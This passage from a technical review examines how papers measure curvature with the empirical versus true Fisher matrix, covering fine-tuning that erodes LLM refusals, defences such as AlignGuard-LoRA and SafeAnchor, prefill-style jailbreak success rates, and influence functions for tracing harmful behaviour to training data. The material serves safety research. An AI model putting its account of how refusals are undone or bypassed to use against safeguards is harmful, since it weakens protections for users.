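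With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness, even though harmfulness varied widely across data sets (for Llama, from 1.10 after the mathematics problems to 4.89 after openly harmful data). The paper suggests that either LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which a matrix computed before fine-tuning cannot capture, or second-order effects matter more under LoRA.

The given labels also make the score simpler than the theory suggests. Writing out the empirical Fisher gives

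dᵀF̃d = (1/N) Σₙ (gₙ·d)²

where gₙ·d is the first-order change in the log-probability of completion n. The score is therefore the average squared change that the update should cause in the log-probabilities of 100 safe answers. It makes sense that this would often predict harm, and it would do so even if the theory about curvature were wrong. But squaring removes the sign, so an update that makes the safe answers more likely scores as high as one that makes them equally less likely.

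The score also grows with the squared length of the update d, so data sets that move the weights further tend to score higher. Random projection makes this worse because, after compression to 4,096 numbers, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size. If the true cosine between the update and the gradients is smaller than that, which is plausible with millions of weights, the score mostly measures the update's length. Comparing the score with the squared length alone would show how much the Fisher adds.

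The paper's main theoretical result is that damage to alignment grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time t. Fine-tuning first moves the weights at right angles to the sensitive directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path towards them. The experiments do not test the fourth-power law, and the published proof has a gap. The proof bounds the damage from below by a term of order t⁴ minus an error of order t³, but for small t the error can be larger than the t⁴ term. Closer treatment of the cubic error might repair the proof, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

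### Flatter, or only more certain?

Guo and colleagues measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher. Safety training lowered sharpness about 100-fold across most of the network. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last layer's feed-forward block, while it kept falling in the middle layers. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training flattens the geometry of refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning sharpens it again near the output, where small updates can then disrupt refusals.

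A simple calculation, which none of these papers makes, shows how much of this pattern could come from the choice of labels. Suppose the model either refuses, with probability p, or complies, and the given label is always a refusal. The empirical Fisher of the raw score is (1 − p)² and the true Fisher is p(1 − p), as in the earlier two-class example.

| Stage | Probability of refusal, p | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher |
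|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| After safety training | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Safety training lowers the empirical Fisher 8,100-fold but the true Fisher only 9-fold. Harmless fine-tuning then raises the empirical Fisher 100-fold and the true Fisher 9-fold. Both fall and then rise, so some of the flattening may be real, but the empirical Fisher greatly exaggerates it.

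If the probability p that the model gives the observed label rises from 0.1 to 0.91, the empirical Fisher falls exactly 100-fold, while the true Fisher falls by 9%. A drop in p from 0.99 to 0.967 is enough to raise the empirical Fisher 11.2-fold, while the true Fisher rises 3.3-fold.

The label is a particular refusal in GPT-4o's words, and a model that refuses in its own words may assign that text a low probability. A starting probability of 0.1 could therefore be plausible, even though the model was already a chat model before the extra safety training and gave unsafe answers to only 6% of requests on the main benchmark (55% on another). So part of the 100-fold fall could come from learning GPT-4o's phrasing.

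The timing also makes it hard to treat sharpness as the cause, because Guo and colleagues measured the 11.2-fold rise after the refusals had failed. The rise could be a symptom of that failure. If fine-tuning makes the given refusals less likely, their residuals grow, which tends to raise the empirical Fisher. Measurements during fine-tuning would help, since a rise that caused the failure should appear before the refusals weaken.

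### How much can 100 refusals reveal about rank?

Neural networks usually have a few directions with much higher curvature than the rest, so showing that refusals are special requires comparing them with other data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* shows a steeply falling spectrum of eigenvalues for safe completions but doesn't show the spectrum for other data. Guo and colleagues compare refusals with answers to science questions. They divide the largest eigenvalue by the sum of the top 64 and get 0.491 for refusals and 0.271 for science answers. The gap is wider in the second-to-last layer, with 0.718 for refusals and 0.223 for science answers.

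With 100 examples, each matrix has a rank of at most 100, which is low compared with the millions of weights in a layer. The comparison therefore shows only how the total is spread over those 100 directions, and similar wording across the examples can concentrate it in fewer of them.

Suppose that 100 gradients have the same length, and that each is the sum of a part common to all of them and a part orthogonal to the common part and to the other gradients. Let c be the common part's share of the squared length, which is also the cosine between any two gradients. The empirical Fisher then has one eigenvalue of c + (1 − c)/100 and 99 eigenvalues of (1 − c)/100, as fractions of their sum. This model gives the reported shares if c is 0.37 for refusals and 0.18 for science answers. GPT-4o's refusals probably resemble one another more than answers to different science questions do, so a cosine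 twice as high would not be surprising.

The real spectra are more concentrated in their largest eigenvalues than the model predicts. The five largest account for 65.7% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 51.6% for science answers, compared with 52% and 32% in the model. Similar wording among the refusals could still explain much of the difference between the two data sets.

Guo and colleagues also measured this concentration in the baseline model, before it had trained on the refusals. At that point, the part the gradients had in common was the direction in which training on these refusals would first move the weights. This common part would vanish on average if the labels were sampled from the model, because the gradients of sampled answers average to zero for every prompt. A direction that really separates refusing from complying could still be detected with sampled labels, since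 the gradients for sampled refusals and sampled compliant answers would point opposite ways along the same line.

A fairer control would use harmless texts with equally uniform wording, such as stock greetings. If they gave the same concentration, the concentration would not be specific to safety.

Guo, Wu and Yiu also say the sharp drop in the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues confirms that safety information has a low rank. But they compute the matrix from 500 examples, and each LoRA layer in their Llama-2 experiments has about 131,000 trainable weights. At least 99.6% of the eigenvalues are therefore zero whatever the data contain.

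### Is the damage near the output?

Fine-tuning must have changed more than the size of the residual, because the empirical Fisher fell in the middle layers and rose in the last. By the chain rule, the gradient in every layer contains the residual at the output. If fine-tuning had only increased that residual by a common factor, the empirical Fisher would have risen by the same proportion in every layer.

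That could be a real change in how the layers process harmful prompts, as Guo and colleagues believe. But each token in a refusal has its own residual, and fine-tuning may make the opening words unlikely while the later words stay easy to predict once the refusal has begun. If the opening words depend more on the last layer, this could produce an uneven pattern without any increase in curvature.

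The size of the rise also fits the two-outcome model poorly. If the probability of refusing had dropped from 0.99 to 0.4, roughly in line with the benchmark, the empirical Fisher would have risen 3,600-fold, far more than the measured 11.2-fold. This may be because the 100 refusals come from the training data, and their probability fell less than that of refusals to new requests. Their average log-probability before and after fine-tuning would show how much it fell, and the code that computes the gradients already produces this number.

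When Guo and colleagues repeated the measurement with a model trained on the science questions, sharpness in the last layer rose only 1.2-fold. This supports their claim that the change is specific to safety. It is weaker evidence against the residual explanation, because the model still answered most of the science questions correctly, so the residuals probably grew less.

Guo and colleagues also present evidence that does not depend on the Fisher. They used a technique called activation patching, in which they ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same harmful prompts, copied the aligned model's internal state after one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the remaining layers run. They measured the effect at the start of the reply using the refusal margin, the highest raw score of any refusal token minus the highest raw score of any compliance token. Copying the state after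 the final layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin.

This confirms that the fine-tuned model can still turn the right internal state into a refusal, but it doesn't show that the damage is in the final layer. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow that layer, so copying its state is almost the same as copying the answer, and would restore most of the margin even if the damage were much earlier. The effect at other depths is more useful evidence. Guo and colleagues report that it grew with depth and was largest at the final layer. A sharp jump between the last two layers would be good evidence that the damage is in the final one.

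Other tests suggest that fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing the knowledge behind them. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0%. Starting each reply with a fixed apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training. The apology test is weaker evidence because an apology naturally leads to a refusal, even in a model with little safety training.

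Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss. With 100 harmless training examples, ASAM reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 42.1% in Llama and from 67.5% to 24.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, another chat model. This is some evidence that sharpness plays a role. However, ASAM flattens the loss on the harmless data, and they do not report whether it also reduced the sharpness of refusals in the last layer.

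Bach and colleagues also conclude, from losses alone, that fine-tuning leaves safety mechanisms largely intact. Across examples, the correlation between the loss before and after fine-tuning was 0.85 to 0.99 for harmful content, and −0.47 to 0.86 for code, medical questions and reading comprehension. They also mapped the curvature of a Llama-3 model's loss by shifting its weights over a grid in two directions. By their correlation-based measure, fine-tuning changed the map by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions.

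These results are consistent with the 11.2-fold rise, because a correlation does not depend on scale. If the curvature had risen 11-fold everywhere on the map, the measured change would have been zero. The correlation of losses is also a poor indicator of behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.995, even though LoRA fine-tuning had raised the share of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%.

The most useful follow-up would repeat Guo and colleagues' measurements with the same prompts, layers and versions of the model, but with replies sampled from each version instead of GPT-4o's refusals. If safety training still lowers the largest eigenvalues about 100-fold, the flattening is real, but if it lowers them only a few-fold, most of the reported change came from using GPT-4o's refusals as labels. Each prompt would need many sampled replies, because a confident model rarely produces the unlikely answers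 that contribute most to the true Fisher.

After fine-tuning, many of the model's own replies comply with the request, so its true Fisher partly measures how sensitive compliance is. A further test could check whether refusals have become more fragile by making equally small changes to the last layer before and after fine-tuning and measuring how much the probability of refusing changes.

### Do the defences depend on the right matrix?

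A defence can work even if its matrix does not measure what its inventors say it does. Das and colleagues tested AlignGuard-LoRA on a Llama 3 model with a benchmark of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on summarisation lowered the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 91.3% to 71.4%. With AlignGuard-LoRA, the rate was 92.3%. The paper describes this as a 50% reduction in drift, but by these figures AlignGuard-LoRA eliminated the drift.

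Das and colleagues checked that their directions matter for safety by moving the weights along each one and measuring the change in refusals. Directions with larger eigenvalues had larger effects. This partly makes up for the mismatch between the task loss and the behaviour they want to protect, but the same directions may matter just as much for other behaviours. Repeating the test with a harmless skill would show whether the directions are specific to alignment.

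The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, are hard to interpret. Removing the Fisher penalty raised drift by about 17%, and removing a separate penalty on overlap between the safety and task updates raised it by 14.8%. Another passage gives 8–15% for removing any single component. The paper does not make clear whether these figures are percentage points, which would make the effects large, or percentages of the small drift that remains under AlignGuard-LoRA, which would make them negligible.

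The method penalises movement in the directions where the new task's gradients are largest, so it may preserve refusals partly by slowing learning. A better test of the Fisher would replace it with an equally strong penalty in every direction.

Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. They measured safety by averaging scores for refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias.

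| Method | Safety score | Average score on the new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| LoRA with EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor depends on the scale of the empirical Fisher as well as its directions. It removes the part of each update that lies along the leading safety directions, then adds back a fraction

α = max(0, 1 − 0.5 × trace)

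where the trace is the sum of the layer's eigenvalues. When the trace is small, α is close to 1 and the method adds back almost everything it removed. The trace is small when the model gives the 500 answers a high probability, so the projection, like EWC, protects least what the model has learned best. The true Fisher would again reduce this problem without removing it.

SafeAnchor has other protections that do not use the Fisher matrix. It penalises the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the safety prompts before and after each stage, and it adds safety training when refusals drop too far. The KL penalty directly measures the change in predictions that the true Fisher only approximates, so it could account for much of the gain. The overall safety score does not show how much each protection contributes.

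Bach and colleagues repair a model after fine-tuning with an update designed to raise the loss on harmful data while changing the loss on ordinary data as little as possible. The update reduced harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks that supplied the first few words of a compliant reply still succeeded 63.0% of the time on the repaired Llama model, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% in the original model.

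The L-BFGS estimate of curvature is rougher than its name suggests. It uses about ten pairs of vectors, each consisting of a step in the weights and the resulting change in the gradient. The length of the second vector relative to the first indicates how strong the curvature is, but the code scales both to length 1, which discards this information. A simpler method that combined the gradients on harmful and ordinary data left harmful responses at 22.0%, so the full procedure clearly adds something, but it is less certain that the benefit comes from measuring curvature.

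Scoring weights on given refusals can also help without a curvature matrix. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) scored each weight of Llama-2-7B-Chat by the absolute size of its gradients on given refusals, then froze the highest-scoring weights while the model learned mathematics. Freezing them cut the average attack success rate over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak from 20.8% to 9.2%, and lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems only from 41.2% to 40.4%. Absolute gradients also shrink as the model becomes more certain, though more slowly than the squared gradients in the empirical Fisher. Freezing the same number of weights at random would show how much of the benefit comes from the scores.

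## How does the choice of curvature matrix change influence functions?

An influence function estimates how a model's answer to a query would change if one training example had counted for more or less in training. The estimate uses the inverse of a curvature matrix, so a Fisher entry that is too small inflates the estimated influence, whereas in EWC it weakens the penalty.

### From a reweighted loss to an influence score

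Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a training example z, and J(θ) the average loss over all N examples. Now multiply the loss of one example, zₘ, by 1 + ε. The trained weights become a function of ε:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimise J(θ) + (ε/N) L(zₘ, θ)

At ε = 0 these are the original trained weights θ*, and at ε = −1 the example has dropped out of the data. The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

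∇J(θ(ε)) + (ε/N) ∇L(zₘ, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H θ′(0) + (1/N) ∇L(zₘ, θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian and θ′(0) is the rate at which the weights move. Solving for that rate requires the inverse of H:

θ′(0) = −(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ*)

Removing the example is a step of −1 in ε, so it moves the weights by about (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ*). If m(θ) is some measurement on the query, such as its loss, the chain rule gives

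change in m ≈ (1/N) ∇m(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ*)

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) derives the influence score as the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. When the score measures the effect on the query's loss, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example was helpful. Some papers use the opposite sign. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), the score is the effect of giving an example more weight, so helpful examples get negative scores.

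Influence functions work well when their assumptions hold, as they do for a model that estimates a mean by minimising squared error. Suppose 100 numbers have a mean of 0, and one of them is 10. Removing it moves the mean to −10/99, or −0.101. The Hessian is 1 and the training gradient for that number is −10, so the influence estimate is −10/100, or −0.100. The true Fisher is also 1, so it gives the same estimate. The empirical Fisher is the variance of the numbers, and if that is 100, the estimate shrinks to −0.001. Thomas and colleagues' version has two coordinates, with variances of 100 and 0.01. There, the empirical Fisher would make the estimated shift 100 times too small in the first coordinate and 100 times too large in the second.

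### How inversion magnifies small entries

Suppose a classifier has two weights, each acting on its own set of examples, with inputs of 1. All the labels are correct, and the model gives them a probability of 0.99 on the first weight's examples and 0.9 on the second's. Averaged over each weight's own examples, the true Fisher is 0.0099 for the first weight and 0.09 for the second, while the empirical Fisher is 0.0001 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

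Inverting the true Fisher favours the first weight by about 9 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 for the empirical Fisher. Practitioners add a damping constant to the diagonal before inverting, which changes both ratios.

| Damping | Inverse true Fisher, first weight to second | Inverse empirical Fisher, first weight to second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 8.3 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
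| 0.1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

With damping of 0.001, the two matrices seem to agree only because the damping constant is ten times the first weight's empirical Fisher value and has mostly replaced it. At 0.01 the order reverses, and the true Fisher emphasises the first weight more than the empirical Fisher does. With enough damping, both ratios approach 1, and the score becomes a plain product of gradients with no correction for curvature.

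Influence also depends on the training gradients, which are 0.01 for the first weight's examples and 0.1 for the second's. If the query depends equally on both weights and there is no damping, the true Fisher gives the two kinds of example almost equal influence, in a ratio of 0.9 to 1. The empirical Fisher gives the first kind ten times as much influence as the second, so an investigator using it would trace the answer to the examples the model had fitted best.

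With damping, even a uniform error in scale matters. If the empirical Fisher were exactly 1% of the true Fisher for every weight, adding 0.001 to it would have the same effect on the ranking of examples as adding 0.1 to the true Fisher. A fair comparison of two matrices therefore needs a separate damping value for each, just as one in EWC needs a separate penalty strength. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* set the damping to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, which corrects for scale. In the two-weight example, this rule gives ratios of 6.4 to 1 for the true Fisher and 17 to 1 for the empirical Fisher, so some of the distortion remains.

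Zhu and Cangelosi write the error of an approximate inverse in each direction as the difference between 1/(true eigenvalue + damping) and 1/(estimated eigenvalue + damping). The formula assumes that the approximation has the right directions, but it shows why errors in small eigenvalues are riskier. With damping of 0.001, underestimating an eigenvalue of 0.0099 by 0.0098 changes the inverse by 817. Underestimating an eigenvalue of 1 by the same amount changes it by 0.01, about 80,000 times less.

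Tests on real networks confirm that damping has a large effect. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the settings of several attribution methods on image classifiers and the language model GPT-2. It measured accuracy with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). To compute the LDS, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and record the query measurement each time. They predict each measurement by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded measurements, so 1 means the predictions rank the subsets perfectly and 0 means they are no better than chance.

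Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS for one method, which inverts the Hessian with an iterative solver. The best settings also differed between data sets and models. Finding them by measuring the LDS takes many retraining runs, which influence functions are meant to avoid. Wang, Deng and colleagues therefore propose a rule for choosing the damping without retraining, and they derive it for influence functions that use the empirical Fisher.

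They also found that scores computed from a later checkpoint sometimes had a lower LDS, but they did not establish why. For methods based on the empirical Fisher, one possible cause is that the residuals shrink during training while the damping stays fixed, so the damping gradually outweighs the empirical Fisher. Repeating the test with damping scaled to the mean eigenvalue would check this.

### Which approximations cost the most accuracy?

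Hong and colleagues used networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, then replaced it with four successively rougher approximations: the GGN, the GGN without interactions between layers (the block GGN), EK-FAC and K-FAC.

The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,617 images of 8 × 8 pixels. For each setting, the experimenters drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks on each half with different random seeds, for a total of 5,000 networks. Averaging over seeds removes much of the randomness of training from the result.

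In general, the closer the matrix was to the exact Hessian, the higher the LDS. The exact Hessian did best, with the GGN equal or slightly behind, followed by the block GGN, EK-FAC and K-FAC. To measure its error, each approximate inverse was applied to a training gradient and the result was multiplied by the exact Hessian. The error is the distance between this product and the original gradient. For a network with eight layers, the table shows how much each of the four steps from the Hessian to K-FAC contributes to the total error and the total fall in LDS. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

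| Step | 10 epochs: share of error, share of LDS loss | 100 epochs: share of error, share of LDS loss | 1,000 epochs: share of error, share of LDS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 4%, 72% | 3%, 19% | 0%, 5% |
| GGN to block GGN | 7%, 13% | 13%, 26% | 8%, 47% |
| Block GGN to EK-FAC | 30%, −2% | 27%, 30% | 51%, 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60%, 18% | 58%, 24% | 41%, 39% |

The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 41% to 60% of the matrix error. According to the abstract, this step also causes most of the loss in influence quality, but in the paper's tables it never accounts for more than 46% of that loss. At 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the GGN accounted for only 4% of the matrix error but 72% of the fall in LDS. The size of a matrix error therefore poorly predicts how much it harms the scores.

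Replacing the Hessian with the GGN lowers scores the most early in training, when the residuals are still large, because the GGN omits the part of the Hessian that is multiplied by them. By 1,000 epochs the residuals have shrunk, and the drop is small. All five matrices also gave similar results by then, so the last column shows shares of a smaller total drop. Deeper networks had stronger interactions between layers, larger errors and lower scores with every matrix.

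The study does not test the empirical Fisher. It also doesn't state whether its K-FAC and EK-FAC matrices used sampled or given labels, so some of the error between the block GGN and EK-FAC could come from using given labels. This is unlikely, because the eigenvalues of EK-FAC moved closer to those of the block GGN as training went on. With given labels, they should have moved further away as the residuals shrank.

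The experiments also inverted each matrix without damping and ignored every direction with curvature below 0.0001. Hong and colleagues did not test other cut-offs. In the two-weight example, the first weight's empirical Fisher is exactly 0.0001, so a fair test of that matrix would need a lower cut-off.

The residuals also appear in the theory. *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix* (Lev and Wilson, 2026) analyses the accuracy of estimators that replace the Hessian with a Fisher matrix and compares them with estimators that use the Hessian. An earlier version, *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024), uses the true Fisher, which is defined with labels drawn from the model. It bounds the distance between the estimated weights and the weights from retraining without one example.

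The bound has three terms. Two of them shrink like 1/n², where n is the number of examples. The third multiplies the residuals by a constant that measures how sharply the network's outputs curve as the weights change, and divides only by n. Removing one example typically changes the weights by an amount that also shrinks like 1/n, so more data alone does not make the third term negligible compared with that change. The third term shrinks as the fit improves, and it vanishes if the outputs are linear in the weights.

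A closer fit therefore improves the guarantee for the true Fisher but makes the empirical Fisher worse. Lev and Wilson note that many influence studies use only the empirical version, and that this version is known to underperform in several settings. Their proof requires each example's loss to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. Deep networks do not satisfy this, so for them the bound is only a guide to where errors come from.

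The Fisher also takes less computation than the Hessian. According to Lev and Wilson, multiplying a vector by the Fisher takes about as much work as three evaluations of the model, compared with four for the Hessian.

### Solving for the inverse more accurately

An alternative to approximating the matrix is to solve (G + λI)r = v step by step, where G is the GGN, λ is the damping and v is the query gradient. A simple solver starts with a guess for r, multiplies it by G + λI, compares the result with v and corrects the guess. Each multiplication uses the network's derivatives directly, so the solver doesn't need to store G or sample labels from the model.

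The simple solver can take thousands of steps because it makes slow progress in flat directions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2025) proposes ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC answer and uses EK-FAC to rescale every correction so that flat directions converge sooner. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

The final answer depends on the GGN in the equation, while EK-FAC affects only how quickly the solver converges. If a developer built EK-FAC from given labels, the solver might need more steps, but it would reach the same answer if it converged. The developer can thus avoid the error that given labels cause without having to sample labels.

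Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested ASTRA on small regression problems, image classifiers and GPT-2, for which they fine-tuned 1,000 models to measure the actual effects. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC with the same damping in almost every setting. Its LDS was often around 0.5 for a single model, and averaging the influence scores over models trained with different seeds often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was on a convolutional image classifier, where ASTRA with averaging reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, which makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers.

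They also found that the LDS dropped when they kept only the strongly curved directions of the solution. The LDS kept rising as the solver improved the solution in flatter directions, even after the strongly curved directions had converged.

Stopping the simple solver early suppresses these flat directions, even if the researcher did not intend it. Running it for J steps of size α has roughly the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ), which is 0.1 for 1,000 steps of size 0.01. In the two-weight example, that would reduce the true Fisher's ratio from 9:1 to less than 2:1. A paper can therefore report a small damping value when the effective damping is much larger.

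Flat directions may carry useful information that only an accurate inverse can extract. This would explain both these results and the threefold gain from extra damping in Wang, Deng and colleagues' study, which seem to conflict because damping suppresses the flat directions. When the inverse is inaccurate in those directions, suppressing them removes more error than signal.

A better curvature matrix does not always give visibly better attributions. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models similar to GPT-2 with and without sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. In their experience, EK-FAC's correction of the eigenvalues did not clearly improve on K-FAC. Their method compresses the gradients first and scales them to equal length, which may remove some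 of EK-FAC's advantage. Their test also measures whether high-scoring examples contain the relevant pattern or fact, while LDS measures whether the scores predict the results of retraining.

### Sampled labels against given labels

Experiments that change only the labels seem to be rare in data attribution, but *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) includes one. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to an image, with squared error as its loss, so the noise serves as the label. The code computes the empirical Fisher using the noise that was actually added, and the sampled version using a target drawn from a normal distribution centred on the network's own prediction.

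The main comparison used 5,000 small photographs of cars and horses and a network with 38 million weights. Both versions used the same K-FAC or EK-FAC approximation and differed only in the source of the labels. Sampled labels gave a higher LDS, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the difference relatively small. EK-FAC improved on K-FAC in every configuration they tried.

The gap may be small because the network can't predict random noise exactly, so its residuals don't vanish as they would for a memorised label. The experiment also included results with the best damping for each matrix, which cancels errors of scale. It doesn't cover the harder case of a classifier, such as a fine-tuned language model, that has memorised its training labels.

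The difference is larger in the same paper's comparison with TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection. K-FAC with sampled targets had a higher LDS than TRAK in all settings. It also worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small damping value, while TRAK often failed completely if the damping was too small. However, the two methods differ in how they compress the matrix as well as in their labels.

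The empirical Fisher's low rank probably explains much of TRAK's sensitivity. TRAK reduced each gradient to 32,768 numbers, but the data set of cars and horses supplied only 5,000 gradients. The empirical Fisher therefore had no curvature in at least 27,768 directions, and the damping alone determined the inverse there. Wang, Deng and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of dimensions. Earlier researchers had seen TRAK's accuracy fall when they kept more dimensions, even though more dimensions preserve more information. The fall disappeared once Wang, Deng and colleagues tuned the damping for each number of dimensions.

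D-TRAK, a modified version of TRAK, gives a further hint that the targets matter. It replaces the target in the loss, which is normally the added noise, with zero. This change has no theoretical basis but raises the LDS. The residual is then the network's entire prediction, so it no longer shrinks as the predictions improve. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the GGN would be the same with either target, because the targets don't appear in it. This is only a hint because the change also affects the training gradients, and the K-FAC method did better than D-TRAK when both were used to predict changes in the loss.

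*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) compared several matrices on the task of finding mislabelled training examples. The full Fisher matrix found the most and did better than an iterative solver for the Hessian. This suggests that a poorly converged solver can do more harm than replacing the Hessian with a Fisher matrix. But the paper did not test a version of the same Fisher matrix computed with the given labels.

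Hong and colleagues' digit networks could be used to test the empirical Fisher directly on classifiers. Their 5,000 retrained networks already provide the actual effects, so adding the empirical Fisher to the comparison would only require computing one more matrix. Researchers would need to tune the damping or cut-off separately for each matrix and repeat the comparison at all three training lengths, because in theory the empirical Fisher should get worse as the fit improves.

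### What do influence functions estimate?

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum where the Hessian has an inverse. Neural networks usually violate this assumption because many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, and developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Even the two-weight classifier's loss has no minimum, because all its labels are right and raising either weight always lowers the loss. Researchers have repeatedly found that influence scores for neural networks match leave-one-out retraining poorly, but they disagree about how much the choice of matrix contributes to the mismatch.

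*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) argues that influence functions with damping estimate something other than leave-one-out retraining. It calls this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, it describes what would happen if one started from the current weights and minimised the sum of

- the average KL divergence between the model's current predictions and its new ones,
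- (λ/2) times the squared distance between the current and new weights, and
- (ε/N) times the loss on the chosen example.

With ε = −1, the last term pushes the model to do worse on that example, while the first two keep its other predictions and its weights close to their current values. With ε = 0, the current weights are already the best solution, even if training stopped early.

For a small change d in the weights, the KL term is about ½dᵀFd, where F is the true Fisher. Setting the slope of the whole sum to zero gives

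d ≈ −(ε/N) (F + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ)

This is the influence formula with the damped true Fisher in place of the Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the formula as exact for this different quantity, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* adopts the same interpretation. Strictly, the formula is exact for an infinitely small ε and an approximation for a full step to −1.

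This interpretation gives a stronger reason to use the true Fisher. In the classical derivation, the true Fisher approximates the Hessian, and one could argue that the empirical Fisher is just a rougher approximation. Here, the true Fisher is used because it measures how far the predictions move when the weights change, which doesn't depend on the given labels. The damping λ also has a meaning here. It sets how strongly the weights are tied to their current values, so choosing a different λ means asking a different question.

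However, an investigator usually wants to know how the model would behave if it had never seen a document. Making a trained model do worse on that document while changing little else may give a different answer, especially if the document shaped what the model learned later. Whether influence scores predict the effects of retraining therefore has to be tested. ASTRA's LDS of about 0.5 to 0.6 shows that they can predict these effects moderately well, even for networks that violate the classical assumptions.

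Part of the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining comes from the test itself. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different networks, and that difference can be larger than the effect of removing one example. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of the apparent error to this randomness. LDS reduces the problem by removing half of the data at once and averaging over seeds, but it tests predictions about large groups of examples, so a high LDS does not guarantee that the highest-scoring document is the most influential.

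Leave-one-out retraining can also be the wrong target. Among the current doubts about it, Sindlinger and colleagues list its tendency to miss the effects of groups of training examples. If a model learns a fact only from two copies of the same document, removing just one copy changes little.

When training stops early, another approach is to trace an example's effect through the course of training. SOURCE does this by dividing training into segments and treating the curvature as constant within each. It still needs approximate inverses, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that ASTRA improved its results in most settings too. Accounting for unconverged training and computing a better inverse are therefore separate improvements that can be combined.

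Some failures would remain with any matrix. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random halves of the training data and measured the loss on images generated by the original diffusion model. The loss almost always went up, but the influence scores predicted an increase in about half the cases and a decrease in the rest. They also tended to overestimate the size of the change.

The prediction of equal rises and falls follows from the formula. At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients add up to zero, so the influence scores of all the examples do too, whichever curvature matrix the formula uses. The predicted effect of removing a random half of the data is therefore zero on average, but actually removing half usually harms the model. LDS does not reveal this failure because it compares only ranks, and adding the same amount to every result leaves the ranks unchanged.

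## Can large-scale data attribution support claims about where harmful behaviour comes from?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on several thousand documents, and it starts to give dangerous advice. A safety team would want to know which documents caused this, and whether retraining the model without them would remove the behaviour. Attribution methods rank the training data to identify the documents responsible, but even a good ranking may not show whether retraining would work. If hundreds of documents contribute to the same behaviour, a model retrained without the twenty highest-ranked ones may behave just as badly.

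Published conclusions sometimes rest on the influence ranking alone. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that when language models role-play, the most influential training sequences mostly show or describe similar behaviour. It cited this as evidence that the models were imitating their training data rather than carrying out a sophisticated plan. Testing that claim directly would require pretraining a large model again without those sequences.

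### What do the main methods invert?

The same paper samples labels from the model and warns that using the training labels instead would give the empirical Fisher, which has less favourable properties. Later methods, which aim to reduce computation, mostly use the training labels.

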